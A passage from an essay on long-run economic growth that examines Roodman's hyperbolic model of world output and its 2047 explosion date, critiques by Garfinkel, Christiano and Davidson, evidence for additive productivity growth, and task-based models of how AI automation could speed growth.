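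Roodman's tests of fit are inconclusive. If the model is right, the observations should fall evenly across the percentiles of their predicted distributions, and one observation's percentile shouldn't help to predict the next. The fits with annual data fail both tests. Those with ten-yearly data pass the first but fail the second, and Roodman concedes that they may pass only because a poor fit is harder to detect with fewer points.

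The last column of the table shows that, in the fit to the full series, a world starting from the output of a million years ago has only a 2% chance of ever taking off. This is because estimated output then was $50 million, below the $77 million at which reinvestment and depreciation balance in that fit. When Roodman ran 99 simulated histories from that point, one exploded and the others dwindled. Perhaps humanity was lucky, and only lucky histories produce people who can study them. He thinks the other explanation is that the model is incomplete, "which surely it is". The balancing level is also very uncertain, so the 2% figure seems a better reason to distrust the fit than to conclude that humanity was lucky.

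Under the preferred fit, takeoff is nearly certain but its timing is very uncertain. Roodman shows twenty simulated histories that begin in 10,000 BCE. One takes off by 3000 BCE, and some still have not by 5000 CE. The median takeoff year is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

### How firm 2047 is

Starting from 2019 narrows the range a great deal. Roodman gives a 95% confidence range of ±16 years for the median date, or 2031 to 2063, which reflects uncertainty in his estimates. The random shocks add further spread. With his estimates held fixed, his formula puts about 90% of explosions between 2039 and 2059.

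He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible without making it inevitable. In the preferred fit, the chance that output never explodes from its 2019 level is about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the equation is right and will stay right, so it isn't a probability about the real world. The fitted equation puts output growth in 2019 at about 7% a year, but actual growth was 2.9%.

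Roodman also tested how much errors in the ancient data matter. He multiplied every figure by e^(−h) in one test and by e^h in another, where h is 1 for the oldest figures and close to 0 for modern ones. Cutting the oldest figures to 37% of their value lowers B to 0.492 and moves the median date to 2050, while raising them to 272% increases B to 0.616 and moves the date to 2043. These results suggest that the median date changes little with errors that all run in one direction and fade smoothly with time. The test doesn't cover errors that vary from century to century, which could change the shape of the series.

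Using De Long's figures changes the results more. Those figures end in 2000, so Roodman ended his own series there too. His series then gives a B of 0.595 and a median date of 2031, while De Long's gives a B of 0.517 and a median date of 2022, which has already passed.

The earlier estimate of 2031 may be more informative. That was the explosion date from his own series with data to 2000, 31 years away. Adding data to 2019 moved the date to 2047, 28 years away, so the explosion had come only three years closer in 19 years.

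By contrast, the model underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century. When Roodman refitted it to data ending in 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each fit included the growth up to the previous date. Because the equation's shocks are independent, it can account for the industrial revolution only as a long run of positive shocks. Hanson's separate growth modes avoid this problem but require fitting more constants.

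### Population and income per head

Roodman also fitted the equation to other series. For population since 10,000 BCE, B is 0.558, almost the same as for output, but the median explosion date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The date is much later because the fitted equation puts population growth in 2019 at only about 1.2% a year.

Kremer's estimates of B for population ranged from 0.91 to 1.43. Least squares had an upward bias of 0.019 in the simulations, far too little to explain the gap. Kremer's data ended in 1990, and the slower population growth since then probably explains some of it.

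The model fits income per head badly. The fit gives a B of 1.70 and an explosion in 2028. On a smooth curve with that exponent, income per head would already be growing by nearly 30% a year two years before the explosion. When the same fitted model is started in 10,000 BCE, its median explosion date is around 6800 BCE. Income per head was nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose steeply, a pattern that is hard to reproduce with a one-variable equation. Roodman didn't expect a good fit, because people don't reinvest income per head to produce more income per head.

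He used France to represent countries near the technological frontier because its records are good and it was fairly advanced in both Roman and modern times. Its income per head gives a B of 0.945 and a median date of 2065, but the standard error of 43 years makes that date too imprecise to be of much use.

### Where steady growth comes from

Roodman argues that the standard models in economics lead to steady growth only because economists assume it, so they are a weak reason to reject an equation that leads to infinity.

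The usual starting point is the model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s. Output depends on technology, capital and labour, and people invest a fixed share of it in new capital. Technology and labour grow at constant rates that the model doesn't explain. In the long run, with the Cobb-Douglas form,

growth of output = (growth of technology)/(1 − α) + growth of labour

where α is the exponent on capital. If α is 0.3 and technology and labour each grow by 1% a year, output grows by 2.4%. If technology grows by 2% instead, output grows by 3.9%. Saving more makes the economy richer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. The steadiness of output growth comes entirely from the steady growth of the two inputs from outside.

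Roodman removes the outside inputs. In his example

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3

where A is technology, K capital, P population and H skills. Natural resources have the remaining exponent of 0.1, but they are fixed, so he leaves them out. Each of the four inputs grows when society reinvests output in it, and depreciates otherwise.

Doubling capital, population and skills raises output 1.87-fold, less than double because resources are fixed. If technology doubles too, output rises 3.73-fold. A larger economy therefore has proportionally more to reinvest, and growth speeds up. Growth is steady only if the exponents balance exactly, just as it is steady in the simple growth equation only if B is exactly 0. Otherwise growth accelerates or dies away.

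The example is also extremely sensitive to where it starts. Roodman ran it twice, with the starting stocks of technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 and then at 0.03107. In the first run, output stays low for a very long time and then explodes around 1800. In the second, with stocks only 0.3% smaller, depreciation outpaces investment and the economy never escapes poverty.

This sensitivity is one reason he fits an equation with one variable and random shocks. Nobody can measure ancient stocks of technology and skills precisely enough to predict when such a system takes off, so he lets the shocks stand in for the missing detail. The mathematics also partly supports the simplification. As the full system nears an explosion, all the exploding inputs reach infinity at the same time, and each comes to roughly follow the simple growth equation.

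The example assumes that research gets harder as technology advances. The elasticity is −0.5, so a 1% rise in technology cuts the progress from a given amount of research spending by about 0.5%. The elasticity would have to fall to about −9 to remove the explosive tendency. Roodman calculates a value of about −3 from US research data for 1930 to 2015, collected by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. So research can get much harder without stopping the acceleration, provided that everything else in the model holds.

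The fit to world output implies an elasticity of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so there is no clear sign that research got harder over the very long run. The large difference from −3 could mean that something changed in the last century, although the two figures cover very different periods and rest on different calculations.

Roodman is right that the standard model assumes its steady growth. But his alternative assumes that more output leads to more people, which is also questionable. He includes a small shift of investment from having children to educating them as technology improves, but this effect is much weaker than the demographic transition.

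The economist Charles Jones has proposed population growth as the natural source of steady economic growth. Roodman objects that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing steadily, averaging 1.7% a year since 1820. This is a problem for the simplest version of the idea, but less so if a growing share of people went into research, because the number of researchers could then have risen steadily even as population growth slowed. That share can't rise forever, and on this account economic growth will slow when it stops rising.

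### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. Like Johansen and Sornette, he thinks a singularity marks the point where something the model ignored starts to matter. Time lags could be one such factor. The equation assumes that output turns into new inputs instantly, which may be harmless when growth is 1% a year but makes little sense when it is 1% an hour. A simulation that runs in finite steps never reaches infinity.

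On the straight-line version of the fit, world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. If anything could produce growth on that scale, Roodman thinks the most plausible cause is artificial intelligence that can plan and act in complex situations as well as people do. He adds that a future statistician might count the welfare of artificial minds as part of world output.

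The model also has people reinvesting according to fixed rules however fast the world changes, but they would surely save and spend differently if output were doubling every few months.

Growth also faces physical limits. The economy depends on energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and production uses up materials. The original example holds natural resources fixed, so the economy never depletes them. Roodman therefore reran the explosive version, letting resources renew themselves by 0.1% a year while economic activity depletes them.

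At first the slow growth of resources helps, and takeoff begins about 1,000 years sooner. But as output surges, it consumes resources much faster than they recover, so resources crash and output falls to zero.

He picked the numbers for this illustration and hopes it is unrealistic, partly because people would respond to the shortage. But it shows a limit of every fit to past output. Both runs show thousands of years of slow growth followed by rapid acceleration, and they differ only in what comes next. Someone who fitted the simple equation to the early part of either run would predict an explosion. The fitted model's 1 in 10^69 chance of avoiding an explosion depends on leaving out anything that growth could exhaust.

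Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could lurch up or down. This follows from his model, in which steady growth hardly ever occurs. The conclusion is loose enough to fit very different futures, but it fits the past 60 years least well, when growth neither exploded nor collapsed. He accepts that this steady growth could be a temporary departure from acceleration or the start of a lasting slowdown.

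## 2020 to 2026: testing whether growth still accelerates

A date such as 2047 has little meaning unless the steady growth of the past 60 years is a pause in a long acceleration rather than its end. Since 2020, researchers have compared the fitted equation with recent growth, examined how much acceleration the record shows when the industrial era is excluded, and studied productivity in rich countries, where the data are far better.

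### How to test for acceleration

One test based on the growth equation is to split the record into intervals and regress the growth rate in each on output at the start of the interval. A positive slope means that growth was faster when the economy was bigger. AI Impacts makes this comparison using De Long's figures without his adjustment for new goods, and describes growth as rising roughly linearly with the size of the economy. Taken literally, that would mean a B of 1, which is higher than the 0.5 to 0.75 implied by AI Impacts' figures on yearly additions to output.

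It is also possible to ignore the level of output and use only dates:

log y = a + b·t + c·t²

The growth rate is then b + 2·c·t. Growth is exponential if c is zero, has sped up if c is positive, and has slowed if c is negative. Even a clearly positive c is not evidence of hyperbolic growth in particular, because this curve never reaches infinity at a finite date.

The result of each test depends on the period. In Roodman's series, growth averaged 1.4% a year from 1820 to 1913 and 3.1% from 1913 to 2019, which would make the squared term positive. But it averaged 4.0% from 1960 to 1990 and 3.5% from 1990 to 2019, which would make the term negative. Similarly, the slope of growth on output is positive for the intervals since 1820 but negative for those since 1950. Significance tests don't settle the matter, because booms and slumps last for years. This makes neighbouring errors correlated,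 so the ordinary formulas overstate the estimates' precision.

To look for a sudden change in growth, researchers usually let the growth rate differ before and after some date, try every possible date, and keep the one that fits best. Trying so many dates makes it easy to find an impressive break by luck, so the result has to meet a stricter standard than if the date had been chosen independently of the data. The method also needs many observations near the break, because a sudden change and a smooth acceleration can look the same in data with one figure every few centuries.

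The most demanding test is to forecast each observation with a curve fitted only to earlier ones. This shows what an analyst at the time would have expected. A curve fitted to the whole record can't show this, because the fit already includes the outcomes it is supposed to explain.

### Where growth fell behind the equation

In this forecasting test, Roodman's model underpredicted early industrial growth and has overpredicted growth since 1960. He sees a similar pattern with his preferred estimates, which draw on all the data. From 1960 onwards, each observation falls at a lower percentile of its predicted distribution than the one before.

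The table below gives a rough version of this comparison, ignoring depreciation and shocks. It uses the smooth curve with B = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047. The second column shows the growth that this curve implies, starting from actual output at the beginning of each period. The last column keeps B at 0.55 but takes the period's actual growth as given, and works out when output would become infinite. If output rises by a factor of r in n years, the time left at the end of the period is

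n/(r^B − 1)

| Period | Growth on the curve | Actual growth | Explosion date implied by actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 2062 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1980 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2036 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 1995 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2002 |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2024 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2045 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.3% | 3.1% | 2055 |
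| 2000–2010 | 5.2% | 3.9% | 2053 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.6% | 3.6% | 2066 |

Growth was faster than the curve in every period until 1980 and has been slower in every period since. The shortfall widened from about half a percentage point in the 1980s to three points in the 2010s. The shortfall starts later here than in Roodman's forecasts because this curve's fit already includes the slow decades. Fits to data that end earlier imply faster growth and earlier dates, such as the 2031 he gets from data ending in 2000.

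The last column also shows that a decade of growth is weak evidence about the date. Growth in the 1960s implied an explosion around 2002, while growth in the 1980s implied one around 2045. In the half-century after 1970, the implied date moved more than 60 years later.

### Recalculating 2047

The 2047 date is easy to check against growth since 2019. The curve then had 28 years left, so its growth rate was

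1/(0.55 × 28) = 0.065

or 6.5% a year. (The full random model gives a similar median for 2020, about 7%.) By 2025 the curve had 22 years left, and output should have risen by a factor of

(28/22)^(1/0.55) = 1.55

Actual growth was far lower. The IMF puts growth at 3.5% in 2025. Growth at that rate in all six years would have raised output by 23%, and the pandemic recession of 2020 probably kept the actual increase below that. By 2025, world output was at least a fifth below the curve. For 2026, the curve gives growth of 8.7%, while the IMF forecasts 3.1%.

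A different starting point gives a later date. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, from $36.8 trillion to $73.6 trillion. Putting r = 2 and n = 19 into the formula gives 41 years from 2019, or about 2060. Using annual growth rates gives even later dates. The 2019 rate of 2.9% implies 63 years from 2019, or 2082. The IMF's growth forecast for 2026 implies 59 years from 2026, or about 2085.

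All of these dates use the same B but different values of s, the constant that sets how fast an economy of a given size grows. Starting from measured growth means assuming that s fell at some point in the last few decades, and that growth will now accelerate again from its lower level with the old exponent. The table gives little reason to expect that acceleration. If growth stays at 3% or 4%, each recalculation will put the explosion about 50 or 60 years from the time it is made.

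Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, made similar adjustments to the full random model. He estimated when annual growth would first reach at least 30%, a common threshold for explosive growth. Roodman's model gives a median of 2043. When Davidson set growth in 2020 to 2%, the median moved to 2110 or later, and with 3.5% it moved to about 2075. The 3.5% version seems fairer, since the model describes the whole world and 2% is roughly the growth rate of rich economies.

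According to Davidson, the change is large because most of the time passes while growth rates are still low. The growth rate doubles 1.8 times between 2% and 7%, and another 1.8 times between 7% and 24%. Roodman's model starts at 7%, as if the first and slowest half of these doublings had already happened.

His more basic objection was that Roodman's equation assumes more output leads to more people, a link that the demographic transition broke. Machines that do the work of researchers might restore the link, but the equation can't predict when, because it assumes the link never broke. Davidson concluded that the model is useful as a sign that growth could speed up dramatically, but not very informative about when.

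The shortfall seems to remove most of the reason for preferring 2047 over 2085, or over no date at all, but not to disprove the long acceleration, since growth also lagged for centuries at a time in the past.

### How much acceleration is left without the industrial era

If recent growth no longer supports the hyperbola, the case for it depends more on the distant past. Ben Garfinkel examined that period in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, which he mostly wrote before Roodman published his results. He tested what he calls the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, which is that from at least the start of farming until the twentieth century, the world economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the economy's size.

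Garfinkel is confident that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued a trend already thousands of years old. A single transition from one kind of economy to another fits the evidence at least as well as such a trend does.

Much of Garfinkel's case is about data quality. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. A regression on those figures may therefore mostly reflect what the book's author believed about ancient population growth. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological datasets that he thinks economists had not analysed before, including population estimates from radiocarbon dates. Most of the series he considered do not clearly show hyperbolic growth, and he judged the best-founded ones to be at least weakly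 in tension with it.

He then excluded the industrial era by regressing population growth on a power of population with data ending in 1700. The exponent's estimated range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. An exponent of zero means exponential growth, so these data can't rule out either a constant growth rate or moderate acceleration. The range does exclude the exponent of 1 that Kremer's simplest model requires.

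The premodern evidence for acceleration in Roodman's output series is fragile. Annual output growth roughly doubles, from 0.039% between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to 0.083% between the year 1 and 1500. But if output in the year 1 was really 1.8 times the estimate, the two rates are equal. Roodman borrows a margin of error of ±75% for population at that date, so a single error near the edge of the accepted range would eliminate the acceleration.

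Garfinkel also objected that Kremer's model can stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data. Based on what he calls shallow reading on the history of agriculture, he also thinks the model exaggerates how much innovation drove premodern growth, because farmers also produced more by clearing land, acquiring draft animals and adopting crops from elsewhere.

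### One phase change or noisy acceleration

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote the longest reply, in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but pointed out that discarding them removes evidence on both sides. Growth was faster in that period than before, which supports continuous acceleration, but slower than a hyperbola would imply. He thought that without those figures, one should mostly return to whichever view seemed more plausible beforehand.

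Christiano found continuous acceleration more plausible than a sequence of three exponentials, which has many more parameters and still fits the period since 1500 terribly. The data for that period are better, and growth sped up over several centuries, not in one jump. He also suspected that people take separate revolutions seriously mainly because of traditional stories about history, which are no more reliable than the population figures.

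Garfinkel replied that a phase change lasting a few hundred years need not look like a sum of exponentials. He also thought the data since 1500 were weaker than Christiano assumed. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population differed by up to 15%. And some of the growth between 1500 and 1800 came from potatoes and maize brought to the Old World from the Americas. He regarded their arrival as a fluke that hides the underlying pattern, although one could also see it as a result of better ships.

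His positive case for a phase change rests on how different industrial economies are from agricultural ones. In the earlier economies, most people farmed, energy came from plants and muscle, news travelled by horse or sailing ship, and organised research hardly existed. Modern countries also show that an obstacle such as bad government can hold growth back for decades, and that growth can surge once the obstacle is gone. Perhaps every premodern economy had several such obstacles.

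Christiano had a good answer to this. If many separate things matter for growth, their effects should usually arrive at different times and add up to a fairly smooth acceleration. A list of differences between the two kinds of economy supports a sudden change only if something made them all change together. Garfinkel thought they did change within a few centuries, whatever the reason, and mentioned the economic historian Robert Allen's account as one possible explanation. In that account, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines profitable, and the machines eventually made research worthwhile. Garfinkel admitted that such accounts are never entirely satisfying.

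Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong number. B = 1 means that the growth rate is proportional to output, but any B above zero still takes output to infinity in finite time, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Rejecting B = 1 would therefore show that Kremer was wrong about the speed of the acceleration, but it would not show that history gives no sign of a singularity. The objection is correct and affects how one should interpret the hypothesis. It matters less for the premodern evidence, because Garfinkel's range for the exponent includes zero as well as most of the values Roodman would consider.

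Roodman was otherwise fairly sympathetic. He thought it quite possible that growth accelerates in episodes and that all of them are in the past. He particularly liked the radiocarbon evidence, which suggests that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. But he doubted that an episodic history makes another acceleration less likely, since Hanson had used such a history to predict one within a century.

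On that point they were partly talking about different things. Garfinkel concluded that there is less reason to expect an explosion than if growth had followed a hyperbola for 10,000 years. That follows if he is right about the data. Hanson's forecast depends on a regular pattern in past transitions, which a single phase change can't establish.

Cold Takes later described the past data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That description is fair for the whole record but probably too generous for the years before 1500, because the data from that period are almost entirely ambiguous.

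### Steady growth at the frontier

Productivity in rich countries is a cleaner test, with annual figures for more than a century. It also tests the theory more directly. If bigger economies generate ideas faster, the effect should appear in technology, which improves first in the most productive countries.

In France, which Roodman uses to represent the frontier, growth in income per head rose and then fell over the industrial era. It was about 1.0% a year from 1820 to 1870, 1.4% from 1870 to 1913, and 1.1% from 1913 to 1950, a period that included both world wars and the Depression. It jumped to 4.0% from 1950 to 1973, then dropped to 1.8% from 1973 to 2000 and 0.7% from 2000 to 2019. The long French record still gives a high B because incomes barely grew before 1800.

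The United States has been steadier, and in 1995 the economist Charles Jones used its lack of acceleration against the growth models of the time. Write A for technology and L for the number of researchers, so that technology adds

A^φ·L

each year. The standard models set φ at 1. Dividing by A then makes the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers, so more research should mean faster growth. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, describe what he found as a key puzzle: measured research effort had increased, but TFP growth had not. (The Jones in that paper is Callum Jones, an economist at the US Federal Reserve.)

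Charles Jones's solution was to let φ be less than 1, so that past discoveries help new ones less, or even make new ones harder to find. Steady US growth then depends on research effort that keeps rising, so extrapolating a constant growth rate is risky too.

A similar question at the other end of the record is when productivity at the frontier began to grow. Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson estimated productivity growth in England from 1250 to 1870. Jones and colleagues cite this work as consistent with a break in the frontier's growth around 1650, more than a century before most accounts date the industrial revolution.

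A start around 1650 fits a long transition better than it fits either a hyperbola or a quick phase change. On the hyperbola that ends in 2047, growth rises from about 0.24% a year in 1300 to 0.46% in 1650 and 0.84% in 1830, and the rise has no starting date, so a break around 1650 counts somewhat against that curve. But the break also means that Garfinkel's single phase change took at least two centuries, and a change that slow is hard to distinguish from acceleration in world data.

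### Growth by constant amounts

Jones and colleagues go further than the claim that growth has stopped accelerating. They argue that TFP grows by roughly the same amount each year, so its percentage growth falls. They compare two equations:

exponential: log A(t+n) = log A(t) + g·n + noise

additive: A(t+n) = A(t) + b·n + noise

If US total factor productivity (TFP) is set at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.025 every year, it initially grows at 2.5% a year. After 40 years TFP has doubled, so the same increase is only 1.25%, and after 60 years it is 1%. Economists have spent decades trying to explain why productivity growth slowed. If TFP is additive, its percentage growth was bound to slow, and it was a mistake to expect a constant rate.

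The two equations are hard to tell apart over short periods. Starting from 1, exponential growth at rate g reaches e^(g·n) after n years, while additive growth reaches 1 + g·n. At 2% a year, the gap after ten years is about 0.02, which is twice the noise if TFP figures are typically off by 1%. It therefore takes about a decade to choose between the equations even when the starting trend is known exactly, and in practice the trend is unknown and may change.

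To deal with this, Jones and colleagues let b and g drift over time and estimate them at each date from past data only. They use US figures for 1890 to 2022, leaving out 1942 to 1946, from a dataset by Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat. From each starting year, each equation gives a probability distribution for TFP ten years later. They score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the actual TFP, then add up each equation's scores to see which one forecast better.

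The exponential equation starts with a 90% weight. Updates are cautious and count only a quarter of each difference in scores. The additive equation's weight stays near 10% until the 1970s, then climbs close to 100% and remains there apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The additive equation's typical error at ten years is 0.26, compared with 0.40 for the exponential equation, on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1.

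The forecasts use a little hindsight, because the main version estimates how noisy TFP is from the whole sample. The result is the same when the noise is also re-estimated each year. It also holds when a few sudden breaks replace the drifting trends, even if the exponential equation gets one more break than the additive one.

The additive equation also forecasts better in all but one of the 23 countries in the international dataset, which covers 1950 to 2022. In the median country, its typical ten-year error is 44% smaller. Jones and colleagues name Ireland as the exception, where multinational firms' profits distort GDP, but their table of errors lists Greece instead. TFP also rose in a nearly straight line in Taiwan and South Korea, during decades of what people often call miracle growth. The evidence from China is ambiguous, with a break around 1980 and some acceleration between 2000 and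 2010.

Professional forecasters' ten-year forecasts of output per hour, converted into TFP, look much more like additive growth than exponential growth. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because a forecaster who believed in exponential growth but kept lowering the rate after each disappointment would produce similar numbers.

Additive TFP grows at a rate of b/A, so its scale exponent in the growth equation is −1. Output per hour slows a little less, because firms add capital as technology improves. With a capital share of 30%, the exponent for output per hour is −0.7, compared with Roodman's +0.55 for world output. Sampling error can't explain a gap this large.

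Part of the explanation is that the yearly increment has not always been constant. In the US data, the increment b is about 0.02 until the 1930s and about 0.07 from 1950 on. Jones and colleagues note that neither equation could have forecast this rise. Philippon had earlier proposed three periods of straight-line growth at the frontier (1650 to 1830, 1830 to 1930, and 1930 to the present), each with a larger increment than the last. Growth has therefore accelerated over four centuries, but in a few jumps, with percentage growth declining between them.

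This resembles Hanson's sequence of modes, except that his modes grow exponentially, and it has the same weakness for forecasting. A straight line fitted to the 1920s would have missed what came next, and the line since 1930 can't show when another jump might come. The additive result is fairly strong evidence that US productivity has not been accelerating since the Second World War. Jones and colleagues tested only two shapes, and they accept that the data could not reject an equation that curves upward more gently than an exponential. But a hyperbola curves upward more sharply than an exponential, so it should fit even worse.

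Additive growth also makes the research puzzle worse. Jones and colleagues suggest their results put φ close to zero, meaning that new ideas add to the stock of knowledge without multiplying it. But if φ is zero, the yearly increase in TFP should rise in proportion to the number of researchers. If research effort doubles while TFP doubles, the yearly increase stays constant only if φ is −1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whom Roodman cites, calculate a φ of about −2.1 on this definition. Linear TFP growth may therefore depend on research effort growing fast enough to sustain it.

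### From a few countries to the world

None of this applies directly to world output, which is population multiplied by income per head. Income per head can rise because the frontier advances or because poorer countries catch up with it. US TFP measures only the advance of the frontier, and only in one country.

The slowdown in world growth also had other causes. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, growth in Roodman's series fell from 5.0% to 3.6% a year. Slower population growth accounts for about 0.8 percentage points of that decline, and slower growth in income per head for about 0.6. Additive productivity growth could explain some of the slowdown in income per head, but not the slowdown in population.

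Growth in the leading economies can also change long before world growth noticeably does. In 1650 England had roughly 1% of the world's people. If its growth rate had suddenly risen by half a percentage point, world growth would have risen by about a hundredth of a point at most, which no estimate for the seventeenth century could detect. As the new kind of growth spread, world output would have sped up gradually over many decades. A good hyperbolic fit to world output therefore can't rule out abrupt changes in the places where the acceleration began.

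Over the very long run, the frontier matters more. Poorer countries can grow faster than the most productive economies only until they catch up, and the UN expects world population to stop growing this century. After that, world output per head can rise only as fast as it does at the frontier. If the frontier economies keep adding a constant amount each year, the world growth rate will fall. Catch-up in large countries could still raise it for a few decades, so a frontier result is a poor guide to world growth in the 2030s, though a much better one to whether acceleration can last.

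## 2017 to 2026: automation task by task, and when it could speed growth

Machines that could do research might restore the feedback between output and ideas that the demographic transition weakened. Davidson argued this in a 2021 report, and *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) summarises the argument as a loop in which more ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

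### Putting machines into the growth equation

Let K stand for every input that the economy can expand by spending output on it, and γ for the weight of those inputs in production. All other inputs are fixed. A is technology, and research receives a constant share of output:

Y = A·K^γ

growth of K = i·Y/K

growth of A = r·Y·A^(φ−1)

Here i and r are constants, and φ measures how existing technology affects further discovery, as it did in Kremer's model. Ignoring depreciation, these equations produce hyperbolic growth if

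γ > −φ/(1−φ)

If φ is −2, close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, γ has to be above two-thirds. In Kremer's economy, people were part of K because better harvests increased the population. Land's share was about one-third, so people brought γ to two-thirds before counting tools and buildings. Since the demographic transition, only capital has counted toward γ, and it receives less than half of US income. If machines could do all the work, γ would be close to 1.

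At γ = 1 the scale exponent B is 1/(2−φ). That gives 0.25 if φ is −2, and 0.5 if φ is 0, which is close to Roodman's 0.55 for the historical record. Full automation would therefore restore hyperbolic growth, though perhaps with a smaller exponent than in the past. If growth had already reached 10% a year, the formula 1/(B·g) gives about 40 years until output becomes infinite if B is 0.25, and 20 years if B is 0.5.

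According to the same summary, Davidson gave a probability of more than 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100. He also reportedly expected over a third of that growth to come from human-level AI. This is hard to interpret, but he may have meant that such AI, if it arrived in time, would have a more than one in three chance of causing explosive growth. The overall probability would then be at least 10%.

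The equations help in judging two common objections, that ideas are getting harder to find and that natural resources are fixed. The first matters a great deal when γ is one-third, but much less when γ is near 1. As for the second, if natural resources have a 10% weight in production, γ is 0.9, and φ would have to fall below −9 to prevent an explosion, the same threshold Roodman found in his example. Neither reply covers resources that growth uses up, which caused the collapse in his other simulation.

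A third objection is that automation will be slow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call this one of the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, but still think slow automation is unlikely to prevent it. Whether they are right depends on how much the economy gains from automating some tasks before others.

### Steady automation and steady growth

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated output as the product of a very large number of tasks. In the simplest version, capital does a fraction β of them and labour does the rest. Spreading each input evenly over its own tasks gives

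Y = [β·(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is the same kind of formula as Nordhaus's, except that σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. A machine can fully replace a worker within a task while the tasks remain complements. For example, a restaurant kitchen can use a machine to chop onions, but extra chopped onions don't make up for a missing cook.

When machines take over another task, β rises. The existing capital has to cover more tasks, while the workers crowd into fewer, so there is more labour in each. The second effect multiplies the effective supply of labour by

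(1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ))

If machines take over a constant fraction x of the *remaining* tasks each year, effective labour grows by about x/(1−σ) a year. At σ = 0.5 and x = 1%, that is 2%. Capital accumulates alongside it, and output per person eventually grows 2% a year too. The number of tasks people do halves every 70 years, but growth and labour's share of income can both stay constant because the remaining tasks become more valuable. The model therefore predicts that a century of automation at a constant rate would not accelerate growth.

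By the same formula, growth of 30% a year at σ = 0.5 would require machines to take over about an eighth of the remaining tasks every year and investment to keep pace.

Full automation is different, because no human tasks are left to hold output back. The earlier equations give these results, assuming that doubling research spending doubles the rate of discovery:

| What machines do entirely | Long-run result |
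|---|---|
| Production, while technology improves at a steady rate | Growth keeps rising, but there is no explosion date |
| Research, with capital's weight in production at one-third | Infinite output at a finite date if φ is above −0.5 |
| Production and research, with fixed resources weighted at one-tenth | Infinite output at a finite date if φ is above −9 |
| Production and research, with no fixed inputs | Infinite output at a finite date for any φ |

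Trammell and Korinek's review of this literature reaches a similar conclusion. Automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not be enough. This differs from the common view that an AI scientist would be sufficient to cause a growth explosion.

### What it is worth to make some tasks free

Most forecasts concern a world in which machines do some tasks superbly and others not at all. Let s now be the share of total costs that goes on the tasks machines master, and suppose those tasks become free and unlimited. When σ is below 1, the exponent on each task's output is negative, so the term for an unlimited task falls to zero. Cost shares are shares of the CES bracket, so the bracket shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, and output rises by the factor

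(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The middle columns of the table apply this formula. The last allows displaced workers to move to the remaining tasks.

| Cost share of the free tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| One-third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | 400 |

The 2% row corresponds roughly to software's share of US GDP, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Infinite software would make the country about 2% richer at σ = 0.5, and less than 1% richer at their preferred σ of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti use one-third of GDP to represent all the cognitive work a person could do remotely with a computer. Making that work free would raise output by less than a fifth.

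These small gains assume that the output of all other tasks stays constant, so the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing afterwards. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the exponent would become −1/(1−σ), and at σ = 0.3 the gain from free cognitive work would be nearly 80%. A programmer who loses their job can't immediately become a good electrician, so the gain over a few years is probably closer to the smaller figure, though over a generation it may be closer to the larger one.

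Either way, the gain happens only once, and it comes late. Suppose that tasks worth 1% of the original costs become free each year, with σ at 0.5 and no workers changing tasks. Growth from this source is about 1% in the first year and 2% when half the tasks remain. It reaches 10% only when 10% of the tasks remain, and passes 30% when about 4% remain.

Erdil and Besiroglu use this back-loading to answer the objection that automation may be slow. In their illustration, full automation eventually raises output 100-fold, and the more complementary the tasks are, the more of that gain arrives at the end. Spread evenly over 50 years, the gain amounts to growth of less than 10% a year, but if most of it comes in the last decade, growth could exceed 30% a year for a while. They also argue that the transition would be slow only if AI that can automate everything needs far more computing power and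 data than AI that starts to speed up growth. Their reply works only if the last tasks are automated.

### Calibrating the future on the past

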